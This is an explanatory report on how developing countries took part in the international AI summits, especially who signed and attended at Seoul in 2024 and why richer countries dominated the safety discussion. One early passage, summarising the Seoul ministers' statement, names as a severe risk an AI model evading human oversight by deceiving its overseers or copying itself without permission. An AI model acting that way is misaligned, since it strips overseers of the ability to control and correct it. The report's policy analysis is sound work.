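# Developing Countries and the Safety Debate at International AI Summits

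## What are the AI summits, and what counts as voicing a safety concern at one?

The AI summits are international meetings about the risks, benefits and governance of artificial intelligence. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next three were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland plans to hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the four meetings so far has produced at least one joint text for governments to sign.

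At the early summits, talk of AI's dangers came mostly from rich countries. It is hard to settle how far poorer countries took part, or whether it matters, without first agreeing on what "safety", "developing country" and "took part" mean, because the answer changes with the definitions.

### The series and its rules

| Official name | Place and date | Host | Joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
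| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul and online, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration |
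| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet |

Only the 2023 summit had "safety" in its title. The host picks the name and theme, and so decides much of the subject. Swiss officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they had chosen the plain "Geneva AI Summit" to suit ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

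No treaty created the summits and no charter fixes their membership, so each host decides whom to invite and which sessions they can attend. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among them. A UK Government (2023) statement from the second day lists only the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies, and includes none of those eight countries.

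Seoul had a similar division. Heads of government met online on the first day (the leaders' session), and ministers met in person on the second (the ministers' session). The same ten countries and the EU from Bletchley's second day signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Even in the leaders' session, the hosts planned to ask only "a limited number of participants" to report on what they had done since Bletchley, according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

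The joint texts are voluntary. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Seoul texts have no penalties either, and they use soft verbs such as "recognize", "affirm" and "intend". A government that signs and then does nothing has broken no law, so it risks little by signing.

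### What "safety" covers

AI safety, broadly defined, is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, but people disagree about which harms it covers. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the nonprofit AI Safety Asia, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) call AI safety "a nebulous concept" whose key definitions remain contested. They include fairness, transparency and accountability in AI safety but distinguish it from AI security, the protection of AI systems against attackers. Others use the term only for the dangers of the most powerful systems.

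Those systems are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration's definition is a little wider, since it also includes specialised systems with similarly dangerous abilities. Which models qualify changes over time. Chua and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that might have counted as frontier AI when it was released in 2022 but is now commonplace.

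The term "severe risks" comes from the ministers' session at Seoul. The ministers' statement, one of three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes two kinds. The first is that a model might meaningfully help a group outside any government to make or use chemical or biological weapons. For example, an extremist group with no trained biologist might use a model to get through steps that once required one. The second is that a model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving the people in charge of it or by copying itself without permission.

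Societal risks, such as fraud, misinformation, discrimination and job losses, are more ordinary and more likely. Chua and colleagues point to the Philippines, where worry about job losses is sharp because a large outsourcing industry does office and customer-service work for foreign firms. If a foreign bank replaced several hundred call-centre workers in Manila with a chatbot, the workers would lose their wages even though nobody had attacked anything and the chatbot worked as its makers intended.

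Chua and colleagues contrast societal risks with "catastrophic" ones, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. The Seoul ministers set a lower bar for severe harm, which a chemical attack on one city would meet without being catastrophic in Chua and colleagues' sense. Severe and societal risks also overlap, because a frontier model can make an everyday harm worse. The Bletchley signatories gave disinformation as an example.

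The summit texts differ in how they use "safety". The Bletchley Declaration lists it with many other issues, including fairness, privacy and bias, and its passage on "particular safety risks" is about frontier AI. Half a year later, the Seoul ministers opened their section on safety with "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those of models already in use, then gave most of the section to frontier models. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety", and its nearest heading is "Secure and Trusted AI".

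There are decent reasons for either usage. The narrow one keeps attention on harms that nobody could undo afterwards, while the wide one includes harms that people already suffer. The choice affects any count of who raised safety concerns. A Philippine minister who warns a summit about call-centre jobs has raised a safety concern in the wide sense but not in the narrow one. Partly because of the definition, anyone who counts only the narrow kind will probably find that developing countries have few safety concerns. It seems better to use the wide sense and say each time whether the risk is severe or societal.

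### Which countries are "developing"

*Trade and Development Foresights 2026* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, notes that the UN system has no established convention for calling a country "developing" or "developed".

The World Bank's income groups are the most practical way to define "developing country", which from here on means any country the Bank places in a group below high income. On 1 July each year, the Bank sorts economies into four groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) by gross national income per person, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). That figure is the income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad, divided by the population. The Bank smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates and adjusts the cut-offs for inflation.

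In the July 2025 edition, the upper-middle-income group had an upper limit of $13,935 per person, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025). Most of Southeast Asia falls below that line. The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld gives $1,220 for Myanmar, $2,520 for Cambodia, $4,910 for Indonesia and $11,670 for Malaysia. The Philippines, at $4,470, missed the upper-middle-income group by $26 that year. It and Vietnam both joined the group in July 2026, and both remain developing countries by this measure.

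Under this measure, China counts as developing even though its AI companies are among the strongest in the world, so a total that includes China is a weaker guide to poorer countries than it seems. Singapore counts as developed because its income of $74,750 a person is far above the Bank's line, but the United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) lists it among the developing economies of East Asia, along with oil-rich Brunei.

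Singapore's government also describes the country as "developing". Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) choose their own status, and Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2019) called the country "a developing country WTO Member", while adding that it does not use the special treatment open to such members in negotiations. At a summit of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, Singapore's delegation pledged to work with "fellow developing countries" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *3rd South Summit National Statement*, 2024).

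The UN's list counts Singapore as a developing country, but the World Bank's classification does not. The difference matters because Singapore took part in the leaders' session at Seoul and is the only signatory of the leaders' declaration that either source counts as developing.

Many writers prefer "Global South", a term that is more political than geographical, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. "Global Majority" covers roughly the same places. Chua and colleagues use it for regions traditionally thought of as "developing" or as the Global South, to stress that most of humanity lives there. Both terms group very different countries together. In a 2024 index of responsible AI that they cite, Singapore ranked 11th in the world, while Laos and Myanmar were in the bottom 15 percent.

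### From an invitation to influence

"Took part" is the loosest of the three terms. A government can get as far as any of these levels of participation:

1. The host invites it.
2. It sends a delegation.
3. It signs the joint text.
4. It speaks in a session where other governments are listening.
5. It helps to draft the text, or at least proposes wording while the wording is still open.
6. It helps to set the agenda, so that its concern is on the programme before anyone starts to draft.
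7. It joins the technical work afterwards, such as designing tests for AI models.

The order is rough, and governments skip levels. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its statement. Many smaller states have done the same with less attention. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so at least thirty had not endorsed the declaration when endorsements were first counted.

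An invented case shows how little a signature can mean. Selat is a country of forty million people with two officials who follow AI, both of whom also handle data protection. They worry about fraud in which criminals clone the voices of people's children, in the national language, and talk elderly parents out of their savings. Nine days before a summit, the host circulates a draft declaration about biological weapons and loss of human control, with a single mention of "other risks". One of the officials writes a sentence on fraud, clears it with the central bank and submits it four days later. The host's diplomat replies that the larger delegations settled that paragraph two weeks ago. Selat's lawyers find nothing binding in the draft and see no reason not to sign. The deputy minister flies out, listens for a day and signs the declaration without having changed any of its wording.

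The timetable is plausible. The Council of the European Union approved the wording of the Paris summit's joint statement in a procedure that opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the next evening, four days before the summit began. Italy, a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, attached a note saying it had too few details about one of the initiatives in the text to decide whether to join. The Council's papers do not show who wrote the statement or when governments outside the EU first saw it.

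Preparation before the summit also involved a smaller group of countries. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, report that the Paris working group on governance, which they chaired for India and France, brought together 29 states for seven months. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries among its signatories. Membership of the working group did not guarantee a role in drafting the statement, but it gave states a chance to be heard that at least half of the eventual signatories did not have.

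A government can sign a declaration after its text has been agreed. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the other governments had agreed on it, so it could not have influenced the wording.

Countries can also have influence after a summit. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the ten countries and the EU in the leaders' session set out to build a network for the science of AI safety, including shared tests and data. Much of that work falls to AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks. A country without such an institute or an equivalent has no obvious representative to send to the network.

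A government voices a safety concern when it names a harm from AI and asks other governments to act on it, whether in a speech, in proposed wording or in an agenda item. Signing a list of harms that others wrote is evidence of agreement, but weaker evidence of concern. Signatures are also by far the easiest evidence to find, because hosts publish the names of signatories and seldom publish rejected amendments. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish Selat from a country that had nothing to say, or from one that wrote half the text.

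## Who took part in the Seoul summit, and who signed which text?

Governments signed two texts at Seoul. Ten countries, all of them rich, and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May 2024. Twenty-seven countries, nine of them developing, and the EU signed the ministers' statement the next day. The signatures are easy to check, but it is harder to tell which governments attended and harder still to find out what most of them said.

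### The leaders' declaration

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Singapore is the only signatory from Southeast Asia, and none are from Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

In *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*, a report for The Korea Herald, Son (2024) listed the guests as the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. A South Korean security official said that the leaders' session would focus more on the risks and harmful side effects of AI. Another official said that developed countries at the summit would discuss narrowing their AI gap with the Global South. The session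 most focused on risk therefore had no head of government from a developing country. The head of the UN could raise poorer countries' concerns there but could not sign anything on their behalf.

The declaration does not contain the phrase "developing countries". The leaders acknowledged that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and promised to include a wide range of international stakeholders in later conversations. They also called for narrowing the digital divides between and within countries.

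The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the annex on safety science, the more practical of the two documents. Besides sharing tests and data, they might monitor harms and incidents and exchange information about what models can do. The UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had AI safety institutes for such work, according to the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The annex describes the future network as one "among key partners" and contains no procedure for becoming a partner, though the membership later widened.

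### The ministers' statement

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has a longer and more varied list of signatories. The table sorts the 27 countries that signed by region and by their World Bank income group at the time.

| Region | High income | Developing |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Singapore | Indonesia (upper-middle), Philippines (lower-middle) |
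| East Asia | Japan, South Korea | None |
| South Asia | None | India (lower-middle) |
| Africa | None | Kenya (lower-middle), Nigeria (lower-middle), Rwanda (low) |
| Latin America | Chile | Mexico (upper-middle) |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Türkiye (upper-middle) |
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Ukraine (lower-middle) |
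| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | None |
| **Total** | **18** | **9** |

The Bank moved Ukraine up to the upper-middle group six weeks later, which leaves the total at nine.

A third of the signatories were developing countries, a small fraction of the more than 130 economies that the World Bank placed below high income at the time. The developing-country signatories still accounted for most of the signatories' combined population, because India alone has more people than the eighteen high-income signatories together.

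Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed, but the other seven countries then in ASEAN (Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam) did not. The hosts had probably not asked those seven, so their missing signatures are poor evidence of indifference. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Seoul summit used the same invitation list as Bletchley. The thirty countries on that list can be identified from the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice about expert advisers, since each country invited to Bletchley could nominate one. The only Southeast Asian countries in the notice are the three that signed.

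All 27 signatories at Seoul came from those thirty. The three that did not sign, Brazil, China and Ireland, had all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico had not signed at Bletchley but did sign at Seoul. The number of developing countries that signed the main text therefore fell from ten to nine between the two summits.

### Who was in the room

The UK Government also published a list of participants in the Seoul summit, last updated three weeks after the summit ended. It names twenty governments, all of which signed the ministers' statement except China. It omits four of the nine developing countries that signed (Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria) and four of the eighteen rich ones (Chile, Israel, the Netherlands and New Zealand).

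*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names nineteen governments as "main participants" in the ministers' sessions and lists the adopters of the statement separately. The same eight adopters are missing from the participants, and so is a ninth, Italy. The British list covers both days, and Italy had joined the leaders' session the day before, which would explain why it appears there.

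Neither government explains the difference. Most likely, the eight countries agreed to the text through diplomatic channels without sending a minister, which would fit CSIS's report that attendance was down from Bletchley. The lists may also be incomplete. The Japanese list includes the word "main", so the ministry may have left out delegations it considered less important, and the UK Government had said in its programme that representatives from thirty countries would attend.

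Indonesia's case shows how hard it is to establish who took part. Before the summit, Rizal (2024), in *Indonesia dan Korsel Kompak Sukseskan Ajang AI Global Forum 2024*, reported that the vice-minister for communications, Nezar Patria, had promised that he and his minister would travel to Seoul and that the minister would attend the ministerial meeting in person. Yet Indonesia is on neither list of participants. The two men may have cancelled, they may have gone to the AI Global Forum, a separate event that South Korea's foreign ministry held at the same place on the same day, or the lists' compilers may have missed them.

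The evidence is firmer for the Philippines, which is on both lists. *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a Philippine account of the summit, includes Ivan John Uy, the secretary for information and communications technology, among the ministers who gathered in Seoul.

The three Southeast Asian signatories participated to different degrees, with no clear pattern. The last column of the table covers the expert panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. The report's interim edition came out just before the summit.

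| Country | Leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement | On the UK list of participants | Expert adviser named by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Signed | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | No | Signed | No | Yes |
| The other seven ASEAN members of 2024 | No | No | No | No |

The Philippines had a cabinet member in Seoul, but more than a year later its seat on the panel was still marked "awaiting nomination". Australia's seat was marked the same way, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries. Indonesia had an adviser on the panel but may have had nobody at the ministers' session.

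China took part without signing. South Korean officials told The Korea Herald that China would be absent from the leaders' session but had accepted an invitation to the ministers' session. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China sent officials, researchers and companies in person and joined the second day's discussions on safety. A list of signatories therefore leaves out China, which attended and has by far the strongest AI industry of any developing country. It also includes four other developing countries that may not have attended.

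The nine academic and civil society organisations on the British list did little to fill the regional gaps. Two are Chinese, and the rest have their headquarters in South Korea, North America or the UK. None is from Southeast Asia, South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

### The companies and their home governments

Sixteen companies made their own promises on the first day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, gives their names but not their nationalities. By headquarters, they divide as follows:

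| Home country | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 9 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | 1 |

Of the sixteen companies that signed the commitments at Seoul, Zhipu.ai is the only one from a developing country, and none is from Southeast Asia. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

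Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary but more specific than anything the governments signed.

A company's nationality matters because the commitments give a role to "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. The companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to give trusted actors, including home governments, details that they could not publish. The sixteen companies were headquartered in six countries. The government of the Philippines, whose citizens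 use many of the same models, could read what the companies published, but it would get more only if a company in California or Seoul decided that it counted as a trusted actor.

### Where the ministers mentioned developing countries

The ministers divided their statement into parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They named developing countries twice, in paragraphs 3.2 and 3.3, both under inclusivity. Paragraph 3.2 is about joint research and training to improve those countries' ability to design, develop and use AI. In paragraph 3.3, the ministers encouraged them to take part in "joint efforts and discussions" aimed at progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on matters such as poverty and health. The ministers did not treat developing countries in either paragraph as governments with dangers to report, or ask them to help decide which risks come first.

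The safety part does not single out developing countries, but its duties affect signatories unevenly. In paragraph 1.2, governments accept an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". In 2024, this affected the United States far more than Rwanda. The paragraph also covers the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in a country. This applies almost anywhere people can open a chatbot, so even a government with no AI industry took on some responsibility by signing.

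Paragraph 1.6 comes closest to a safety concern that developing countries might have brought. It recognises a need for testing methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". For example, if testers find that a model refuses an English request to write a fake bank message asking for a customer's password, Indonesia's government still does not know whether it would refuse the same request in Javanese.

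The published statement contains no record of who proposed that clause. It could have come from Indonesia, India or the Philippines, but also from Japan, South Korea or France, which have their own reasons to want tests in languages other than English. The AI Seoul Summit leaders' declaration also promotes linguistic diversity, though no developing country signed it.

According to the UK Government's programme, the ministers met in two sessions. The session on safety dealt with frontier models and serious risks, and participants were to present the work of their national AI safety institutes. The other, on "sustainability and resilience", dealt with energy, labour markets, misinformation and bias. A Philippine minister worried about call-centre jobs could therefore have raised the concern, but in a session whose title did not mention safety.

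Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications confirms that the second session discussed effects on jobs and the mass production of false information. Very little of that discussion reached the AI Seoul Summit ministers' statement, which does not mention misinformation, bias, fraud or job losses. Its section on innovation presents retraining for workers as a way to raise productivity. By contrast, chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight each get their own paragraph.

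Little is known about what individual ministers said. The Japanese ministry reports that its representative presented Japan's institute in the safety session. The Philippine account quotes Uy's view that it is crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", but it is unclear from the account whether he said this in the session. His words repeat the statement's three headings and name no particular harm. The British press release at the end of the summit quotes only the two host ministers.

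One clear complaint on behalf of workers in developing countries did reach the news. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the news agency AFP that people in countries such as India often do the labelling and content moderation behind AI products, while very few people and organisations take the profits. The interview appeared in The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*.

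None of this is evidence that the ministers from India, Rwanda or the Philippines kept quiet. Ministries tend to report only their own contributions, if they report any, and the hosts chose whom to quote. The documents are better evidence of what governments emphasized than of who spoke. The governments that agreed on the final wording put developing countries under inclusivity, not safety.

### Seoul beside other AI initiatives

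The Seoul summit was fairly typical of its time. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the experts on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted the countries that had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the Seoul ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration, the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

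Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none.

| UN regional group | Member states counted | Joined none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
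| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The seven countries that joined every initiative are the members of the G7, and hardly anyone else could have done so, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 countries that joined none depends on the experts' decision to exclude UN texts and regional initiatives, such as ASEAN's guide to AI governance. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024, and if that had counted, every member state would have joined at least one initiative. The count is a good measure of access to the smaller groups in which governments were then writing most of the texts about AI.

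The regional differences are large enough to hold despite these objections. Only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, and three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were the African signatories at Seoul. The developing countries that signed at Seoul came from much the same small pool as those in the other initiatives.

In a second count, only six of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, all high-income countries. The figure comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a ranking with a foreword by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) cite it in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based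 in China.

"Signed" is used loosely here, since two of the index's five items are texts about military AI and another is attendance at the first meeting of the international network of institutes. Canada is missing only one item, a military text. In Southeast Asia, Singapore has all five items, Indonesia has two (Bletchley and Seoul), and Malaysia and Thailand have none. The sample leaves out five of the nine developing countries that signed at Seoul (Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Ukraine), so the index is a better guide to the record of rich countries than of developing ones.

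## Why did richer countries dominate the safety discussion at Seoul?

There are five main explanations. The hosts may have limited the leaders' session to a small group of friendly governments. The agenda may have favoured the few countries that build frontier models. Countries may have cooperated on safety through AI safety institutes, which few of them had. Ministries in poorer countries may have had too few people and more urgent work. Some governments may have avoided meetings that seemed aligned with one side in the rivalry between the United States and China.

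More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about which governments attend and when. Some concern who attended, and others concern who had something to say once there. Southeast Asia is a good place to check them because its eleven countries range from very rich to very poor and their attendance changed a lot between 2023 and 2025.

### Southeast Asia at three summits

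The attendance record below comes mostly from Chua and colleagues. The income groups are the World Bank's at the time of the Seoul summit.

| Country | Income group | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | High | Attended | Attended | Attended |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | Attended | Signed, probably absent | Attended |
| Philippines | Lower-middle | Attended | Attended | Absent |
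| Thailand | Upper-middle | Absent | Absent | Attended |
| Vietnam | Lower-middle | Absent | Absent | Attended |
| Cambodia | Lower-middle | Absent | Absent | Attended |
| Timor-Leste | Lower-middle | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Malaysia | Upper-middle | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Brunei | High | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Laos | Lower-middle | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Myanmar | Lower-middle | Absent | Absent | Absent |

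Two of Chua and colleagues' attendance entries are doubtful. They count Indonesia as absent from Seoul, which matches the official lists of participants, but its government signed the ministers' statement. They also contradict themselves on Timor-Leste, listing it as a Paris attendee in their regional overview but as absent from all three summits in their country profile.

Income explains little about which countries attended. Brunei is rich but attended none of the summits. The Philippines sent a cabinet secretary to Seoul, while Malaysia and Thailand, both richer, sent nobody. Malaysia also missed the Paris summit, which Cambodia attended.

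### The guest list

If the guest list determined which governments took part, only invited governments should appear, and new ones should start to appear once a host invites more.

The day before the leaders' session, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) listed the countries whose leaders were invited. Together with South Korea, the host, they are the same ten that signed the leaders' declaration. The hosts had not invited China. Singapore's prime minister took part "at the invitation of" the South Korean president and the British prime minister, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Without an invitation, a president of Kenya or Indonesia could not have joined the video call, even with a large AI ministry and firm views on biological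 weapons.

The hosts' reasons for choosing those ten are less clear. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* notes that the organisers had pitched part of the Bletchley summit to "like-minded countries", meaning democracies. That would explain why China was left out, but not why India, the world's largest democracy, was. Military alliances don't explain the list either. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951 but was not invited, while Singapore was invited without one. The simplest explanation is probably habit. The same ten countries had been in the smaller meeting on Bletchley's second day, and it is easier for a host to reuse a list than to add one country and explain that choice to forty others. Singapore had also helped at Bletchley by chairing a session, as Ee and Kraprayoon (2025)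 note in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*.

Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the Bletchley summit, said it was kept small because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The hundred or so places were for ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. An even split would have given ministers about 25 places, close to the 28 countries that came.

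The leaders' session at Seoul was a video call, so limited seating does not explain who was invited. Time was limited, though. The call ran from 8:30 to 10 in the evening in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Split equally among ten countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, ninety minutes would have given each just under seven minutes, without counting time for companies. Adding twenty heads of government would have cut that to under three. Limited time explains why the list was short, but not why rich countries dominated it, since the hosts could have given some of the G7's time to others.

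The guest list also explains much about the ministers' session. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore are the only Southeast Asian countries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of Bletchley attendees. CSIS reported that the hosts reused that summit's invitations for Seoul. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the summits as "club-based", and only these three Southeast Asian countries were included in 2023 and 2024.

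Explaining a country's absence from Seoul by its lack of an invitation is somewhat circular, because the meeting was invitation-only. The Paris summit is a better test. It was much larger, with 58 countries supporting its joint statement, and Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia all attended a summit for the first time. If a lack of interest or money had kept them away from the first two summits, it would be odd for all three to have overcome it within nine months of Seoul.

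The guest list does not explain every case. Malaysia, Brunei, Laos and Myanmar also missed Paris, and it is unclear whether France had invited them. The Philippines missed Paris after attending twice. Indonesia was invited to Seoul but probably sent no minister. Explaining these cases requires looking at what happened inside the governments.

### An agenda about frontier models

The safety part of the Seoul agenda was mostly about frontier models, which few countries build. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that training a single leading model could cost a billion dollars by 2027, and reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. If the agenda determined who took part, we would expect the countries that build these models to have attended, and other countries to have joined once the hosts added subjects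 closer to their concerns.

Seats in the leaders' session at Seoul did not depend on whether a country built AI models. If they had, the hosts would have invited China before almost anyone else. The sixteen companies that made safety commitments at Seoul are a fair list of the serious developers of the time, and they had their headquarters in six countries. Four of those countries (the United States, South Korea, Canada and France) were in the leaders' session, but China and the United Arab Emirates were not. Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom were also in the session, although none of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in those countries. Google's main AI laboratory, however, is based in London.

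The agenda widened between Bletchley and Seoul. Nam reported that Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean security official, told reporters the hosts were adding innovation and inclusivity to safety so that participants would discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the British campaign group Connected by Data praised the summit for paying more attention to known harms. But the hosts kept the same guest list. No new Southeast Asian country came, and attendance from the region fell from three countries to two. At Paris both the subject and the guest list were wider, and attendance rose. One comparison is thin evidence, but it suggests that the guest list mattered more than the subject.

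The agenda is a more plausible explanation of who dominated the discussion. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. To set a threshold for biological weapons, for example, someone has to decide how much help a model may give with growing a pathogen before the help counts as "meaningful". Doing this with any authority requires having tested models on such questions, with biologists to judge the answers. The British and American governments had begun to employ people for this work. A minister from Rwanda or the Philippines could ask good questions about a proposal, but would have had trouble writing a rival one.

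The narrow agenda also excluded people in rich countries. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the lack of trade unions and civil society at Bletchley was "still very much present" at Seoul. Cantwell-Corn blamed the way people become experts in AI. Companies pay for much of the academic research and own the computing power it needs, so the people who reach the top of the field have learned to see it in similar ways. If he is right, governments of developing countries and trade unions in rich countries shared a problem, and inviting more governments would have solved only part of it.

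### Cooperation through safety institutes

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders agreed to link up AI safety institutes, and the next day's safety session was to include reports on national institutes. If having an institute decided who took part, the countries present should have been exactly those that had one.

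Countries did not need an AI safety institute to attend. By the British government's count, only four of the ten countries in the leaders' session had one at the time. Canada had just set aside C$50 million for one, out of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, and South Korea meant to open one by the end of 2024, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Being in the group seems instead to have encouraged governments to set one up. Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia later attended the Paris summit without one.

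Institutes mattered more for what governments could do at the summit and after it. By the same count, none of the nine developing countries that signed the ministers' statement had one. When the chair of the safety session asked for reports on national institutes, their ministers would have had nothing to present, however well they knew the subject.

Singapore shows how a safety institute could give a country a role in technical work. In 2024 its government gave that title to the Digital Trust Centre, which had opened at Nanyang Technological University two years earlier, as Chua and colleagues describe. In November 2024 the renamed centre joined the American and British institutes in the first pilot of joint international testing, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Early in 2025 it published tests with Japan on whether language models' safeguards work in languages other than English. That question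 clearly matters to Indonesia and Vietnam, and it reached the technical work through Singapore, a country of six million people that happened to have a suitable laboratory.

A safety institute is more a sign of a government's capacity than a separate cause of its influence. Singapore, for example, had an institute partly because it had spent years on AI policy, and that work had also earned it a part in the discussion.

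### Small ministries with other work

Chua and colleagues suggest that Southeast Asian governments missed summits because they lacked administrative capacity or had more pressing development problems. In Timor-Leste, for example, 48.3 percent of people were poor in 2023 by a United Nations measure that combines health, education and living standards. The government has no AI policy and is still drafting basic laws on cybercrime. Myanmar is in a civil war. An official in either country would have found it hard to justify spending a week in Seoul to discuss models that might copy themselves.

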